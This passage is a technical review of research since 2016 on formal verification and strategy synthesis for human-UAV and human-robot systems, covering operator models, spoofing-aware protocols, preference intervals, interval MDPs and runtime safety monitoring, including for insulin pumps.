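Feng and colleagues propose using this in a loop. The designer analyses the game to find the corner that limits performance, gathers data on what operators do there, redraws the region and solves the game again, repeating until the mission performs well enough. The designer therefore observes operators where the data can change the plan. Feng and colleagues describe the loop for a hypothetical checkpoint but do not run it on the road map.

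They also do not explain how to draw a region from a limited number of observations. If an operator avoids r5 on 20 visits in a row, the true probability of choosing r5 could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A region drawn tightly around the observed frequencies would therefore give too strong a guarantee. Stopping as soon as the mission performs well enough makes this worse, because a region that is too small by chance will be mistaken for success.

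An assumption about the operator can also go into the requirement instead of the model. Feng and colleagues propose specifications of the form

φ_A → φ_G,

where φ_A is an assumption about the operator and φ_G a guarantee about the mission. For the road map, such a specification might require that the mission take at most 700 units on average if the operator sends the UAV to r5 or r6 no more than twice on average. The designer would not need a distribution for each checkpoint, only a limit on the total. But an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If the operator sends the UAV to r5 a third and a fourth time, any behaviour of the UAV meets the specification, including flying in circles, so the designer would need a separate requirement for that case.

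## What others and Feng made of it, 2016 to 2026

After 2016, other work used the UAV model as an example, some of it by people close to the model's four authors. The developers of PRISM host it as a case study, and two of them, Kwiatkowska and Parker, had been publishing with Feng since 2010, according to dblp's bibliography of Feng's papers, *Lu Feng 0001*. Topcu coauthored the 2023 book *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, which teaches synthesis with the same example. These uses suggest that the model is convenient for teaching and for trying out software, but they are not evidence that real operators behave as it assumes.

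### Data from people

In 2019, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues at Duke University, a group that included none of the 2016 paper's four authors, collected data for a related problem. Their paper, *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, cites the 2016 paper as an example of "theoretical exploration" of how people and robots interact. In their problem, an attacker feeds a UAV false GPS signals so that it drifts off its route while its reported position looks correct. The camera still shows the ground the UAV is actually flying over, so an operator can compare the picture with the map and confirm or reject the reported position.

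In their experiment, 36 participants supervised simulated UAVs in a high-workload mission and a low-workload mission. They made 641 attempts to check a position, using three methods.

| What the operator compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
| Terrain | 23.7 per cent | 20.4 per cent |
| Landmarks | 17.0 per cent | 19.3 per cent |

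The percentages correspond to 57 errors in 380 attempts with roads and 31 in 152 with terrain. Even if every attempt were independent, the gap could easily be due to chance, so the data do not establish that roads are the best guide. The overall error rate of 17 per cent is close to the 15 per cent failure rate of Feng's rested baseline operator, but the similarity means little because the latter figure is invented and concerns taking a usable picture.

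Elfar and colleagues then computed flight plans that also advise the operator when to check the UAV's position. In an ordinary stochastic game, the UAV's strategy could depend on the attacker's moves, which a real UAV cannot see. They therefore changed the order of play. The UAV makes several moves first, which the model stores, and the attacker answers them one by one only when a check is due. If the UAV flew north, for example, the attacker may have pushed it north-west or north-east, or left it alone. Because the UAV moves first in the model, its strategy cannot depend on the attacker's answers. After a successful check, the UAV corrects its position and a new round begins.

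On a ten-by-ten grid, the UAV needed a budget of more than four checks for the solver to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst attack. Allowing more moves between checks required much more computation. The model had about 119,000 states for six moves, 490,000 for seven and 2.2 million for eight, and the largest took about 92 minutes to build.

The 641 attempts showed which features of a landscape people use, but did not directly supply the success probabilities in this game. Elfar and colleagues then asked people to rate how similar the two aerial images in each of 100 pairs were, and trained a model to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks. They used the predicted rating in place of the chance of a correct check. They left out the operator's skill and current workload, although their experiment varied workload, and assumed that repeating the task makes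 no difference. Feng and colleagues had modelled skill, workload and fatigue without data, so a planner who wanted all of this in one model would still have had to combine the two approaches and run new experiments.

Researchers can also replace invented probabilities with ones learned from what people do. Topcu did this with Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019). They had people steer in a simulation. In one case study, a wheelchair must leave a room without hitting a vacuum cleaner that moves at random. In the other, a UAV patrols several regions and keeps away from enemy aircraft. They then obtained a probability for each command in each state using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's actions what they seem to be aiming for.

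Their robot blends the person's command with one of its own. The blend has to be random because no single command lies halfway between "up" and "right". If the person would choose up with probability 0.9 and the automation with probability 0.1, an equal blend goes up half the time. The algorithm searches for behaviour that meets a temporal-logic requirement with the required probability and departs as little as possible from the person's own strategy.

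This fits a wheelchair user who misjudges the path of a vacuum cleaner, but it fits the UAV operator of 2015 less well, who may re-task the aircraft for a reason the model does not contain. Blending would then pull the aircraft back towards the old requirement. The guarantee also depends on the learned strategy, so it may not hold for someone who steers differently from the people in the simulation.

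### Explanations, preferences and trust

Feng, at the University of Virginia from 2017, worked on several problems that the UAV method had left to its user, including what to do when a plan fails its requirement. In 2018 Feng, Mahsa Ghasemi, Kai-Wei Chang and Topcu published *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*. In a probabilistic model, a counterexample is often a long list of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the requirement allows. Suppose a planner requires that the UAV enter the ROZ at r8 with probability at most 0.6, and the fast strategy from the earlier road-map calculation breaks this limit. The operator picks r7 at once with probability 0.5, and after one detour by r5 or r6 with probability 0.17. Together, those paths already exceed the limit, and there are many more of them once the model distinguishes every picture, workload and angle.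 A sentence such as "the UAV continues from r7 to r8" covers them all and shows the planner what to change.

A second gap was that somebody still has to choose a point on the Pareto curve. People can express a choice as weights, say 0.3 for time and 0.7 for risk, and the solver minimises the weighted sum. But the same person may give different weights when asked in different ways, so Feng, Chen, Parker and Kayla Boggess let each weight be an interval.

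Their worked example is a rescue robot with a weight of 0.2 to 0.7 for distance and 0.5 to 0.9 for risk. Since the weights must add up to 1, the possible pairs run from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5). The program finds the best strategy for each extreme and records the range of results, here 6.66 to 8.89 road blocks of travel and 0 to 1.12 fire zones. It then computes a multi-strategy, which permits a set of actions in each state instead of prescribing one. The program permits as many actions as it can while keeping every strategy that uses only those actions within both ranges. In the example, the multi-strategy contains two routes, so if fire blocks one, the robot can take the other without a new calculation.

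For this search, Chen and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable is 1 if the multi-strategy permits an action and 0 if not. One of their test cases was an adapted version of the 2015 UAV model. With a fatigue threshold of 20 and narrow weight intervals, the solver took 15.3 seconds and found one state with more than one permitted action. With wide intervals, it took 43.8 seconds and found 5,996 such states. A model of cooperating agents with only 12,475 states exceeded the one-hour limit, so size was not the main difficulty. Chen and colleagues write that the method handles more than a million states, but the largest model in their results has 113,901.

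The weights still need to be chosen carefully because their effect depends on the units. If the sum used time and ROZ visits as the 2015 model counts them, someone who gave risk a weight of 0.9 and time a weight of 0.1 would accept at most nine extra time units to avoid one ROZ visit. On the road map, avoiding a visit adds several hundred, so this person would get the fastest and most dangerous plan despite giving risk nine times the weight of time.

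Chen and colleagues asked people about the results in an online study with 100 participants. Each participant gave preferences in four ways for a delivery robot that had to balance distance, risk and the number of packages collected, then judged plans on three maps. They chose the plan that fitted their preferences over an arbitrary one 63 per cent of the time. When they compared a multi-strategy with a single route, 71 per cent of answers rated the multi-strategy more informative and 56 per cent more satisfying, but participants did not clearly like it better overall. The satisfaction result is fragile because it only just reaches significance, in a test that treats 300 answers as independent although each participant gave three.

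Trust raised another problem, because a machine cannot observe it directly. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, including Feng (2021), plan the route of an automated car whose driver may take over when there is an incident on the road. They use a partially observable MDP, in which the decision-maker sees only signs of the current state and keeps a probability for each possible state. They compare a model of a driver who has a fixed belief about which incidents the car can handle with a model of one whose trust changes with experience and may fall after the car mishandles an incident.

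In the 2015 model, the aircraft's actions could not change the operator's road preferences. When trust can change, the choice of route also affects how the driver behaves later. A car might avoid an early incident that it would probably handle badly, because a failure would lead the driver to take over more often for the rest of the journey. In 2024 Feng and others incorporated trust into motion planning for robots that work with people.

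### Probabilities known only within limits

All these models need probabilities that a planner can estimate only roughly. An interval MDP replaces each probability with a lower and an upper limit. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute multi-strategies for such models in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*. Every permitted choice must meet the requirement for all probabilities within the limits.

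Their small example is a robot with a fast action and a slower one. The fast action reaches the goal with probability 0.78, give or take 0.1, so its worst case is 0.68. The slower action has to succeed twice, and its worst case lies between 0.60 and 0.65. If the robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.65, it may use only the fast action. It may use both if the required probability drops to 0.6, or if better data narrow the uncertainty to 0.05.

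The program sets y(s, a) to 1 if it permits action a in state s, and lets x(s) be a lower bound on the worst-case probability of reaching the goal from s. It then maximises the number of permitted actions,

Σ y(s, a),

subject to two main constraints. The value x at the initial state must reach the required probability. For every permitted action and every admissible distribution P over the next states s′,

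x(s) ≤ Σ P(s′) · x(s′).

Checking the corners of the set of distributions is enough, for the same reason as in an admissible operating region, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. A second version of the program uses duality, a standard result about linear programs, to replace the corners with a few extra variables for each transition. For an aircraft collision-avoidance model with 640 states, this cut the number of constraints from 2.8 million to 60,000 and the time from 145 seconds to 4.3 seconds. Listing the corners was faster when actions had few outcomes. One vehicle model with 567 states took 43 minutes that way and 67 minutes with duality.

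Across the four test domains, the multi-strategies kept between 67 and almost 100 per cent of the available actions in states with a choice, compared with 24 to 50 per cent for an ordinary robust strategy. Some of that gap is by definition, since an ordinary strategy picks one action per state. More surprisingly, for an obstacle course with 113,036 states, computing the multi-strategy took 3.2 seconds, while PRISM's search for a single strategy took 468 seconds.

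The UAV model is not among the four domains, but intervals would suit its operator. In the invented example above with the roads r7, r5 and r9, an interval of 0.2 to 0.6 for each road describes the same region as the three corners and gives the same guarantee. Intervals cannot describe every region exactly, though. The tightest intervals around the smaller region, with the r5 corner at 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3, also allow an operator who picks r7, r5 and r9 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The guarantee is then 340 time units instead of 320, but the limits are easy to state, and a planner can estimate them one road at a time.

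Huynh and colleagues take the intervals as given, so someone would still have to observe a UAV operator's choices and decide how wide to make the intervals.

### Checking the person and the machine during use

A person's behaviour may fall outside the intervals, however wide they are. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), Feng and five coauthors criticise existing formal work for dealing with people mostly at design time, giving the 2016 UAV paper as their example. They propose to predict what will happen next while the system is running, check the prediction against a requirement, and adjust the controls.

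Their main case is type 1 diabetes, where a pump delivers insulin according to a glucose sensor and what the patient reports eating. A neural network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes from the previous 30. The program runs the network 30 times with random connections switched off, and the spread of the predictions gives a band of likely glucose values. The requirement is a temporal-logic formula such as □(glucose > 70), which means that glucose always stays above 70 milligrams per decilitre.

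The monitor measures how far the predicted band lies from the limit of 70. If the band runs from 60 to 80, the margin is between −10 and +10. If it later falls to between 40 and 65, the margin is between −30 and −5. Because the requirement must hold at every moment, the monitor takes the lowest value at each end, which gives −30 to −5 for the whole period, so even the most favourable prediction breaks the requirement. The controller acts on the unfavourable end. Below −20 it stops the steady supply of insulin, and between −20 and 0 it reduces the supply to 80 per cent.

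Dong and colleagues tested this on 30 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical experiments. They compared the monitor with one that checks only the middle of the band, and the controller with the simulator's own.

| Virtual patients | Average warning, old / new monitor | Time in safe range, old / new controller |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 / 23.0 minutes | 90.9 / 96.3 per cent |
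| Adolescents | 9.2 / 23.1 minutes | 80.9 / 85.2 per cent |
| Children | 10.6 / 18.7 minutes | 63.6 / 74.8 per cent |

The longer warnings come partly from caution, since the edge of a band crosses a limit before the middle does. The new monitor was also somewhat less accurate than the old one for adolescents. Dangerous episodes fell in all three groups, but the fall was statistically significant only among adults. Virtual children still spent 19.3 per cent of the time with glucose below the safe range, down from 29.4 per cent. Safety also improved in a second test, in which one simulated car followed another.

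Dong and colleagues prove that if the whole margin is positive, every sequence of values inside the band meets the requirement. This guarantee covers only the network's predictions, and the patient's actual glucose can still leave the band. The 2015 method gives a stronger guarantee, a bound on the average over everything that can happen in the model, but it cannot detect during a flight that the operator does not match the model.

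Feng's stated aims moved in the same direction. The first question in *CAREER* (Feng, 2024), a poster for a project that also funded the work on preferences and on diabetes, is how to verify safety when human behaviour is uncertain and variable. By 2026, Feng's research page was about embodied AI, meaning AI systems that perceive, reason and act in the physical world, often alongside people. Feng writes that for such systems "offline guarantees are insufficient", because a system sees only part of its surroundings, conditions shift away from those it was designed for, and it has to deal with other agents, including people. Safety then needs continuous checks during use. Feng still works on design-time methods, so the claim is that a proof before the mission is not enough by itself.

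For the UAV, this would change what happens when the operator doesn't behave as the model predicts. The 2015 strategy already reacts to every event in its model, but it never revises the model. Suppose the model sets the delegation probability at 0.5 and the operator refuses to delegate five times in a row at w2. Without loiters, the game still gives a worst-case expectation of 300 more time units, the same as before the first refusal. Yet five refusals in a row have a probability of only 3 per cent if the true value is 0.5, and 33 per cent if it is 0.2, in which case the expectation is 660. A monitor that counted refusals could raise an alarm at this point and have the plan recomputed.

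The monitor could warn the crew while the UAV still had enough fuel to return, but only if someone had calculated beforehand how much fuel the flight home takes from each point on the map. Even then, it could not make the operator delegate.
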